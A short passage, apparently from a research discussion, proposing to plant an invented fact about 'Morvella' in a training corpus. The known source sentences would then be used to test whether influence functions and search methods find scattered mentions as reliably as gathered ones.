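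The invented-fact design could show how far to trust these methods, since its researchers would know which sentences taught the model about Morvella. They could run influence functions and both kinds of search on the finished model and check whether each method found the scattered sentences as reliably as the gathered ones. If a method missed most of the scattered sentences, its results on a real corpus would understate the effect of passing mentions.
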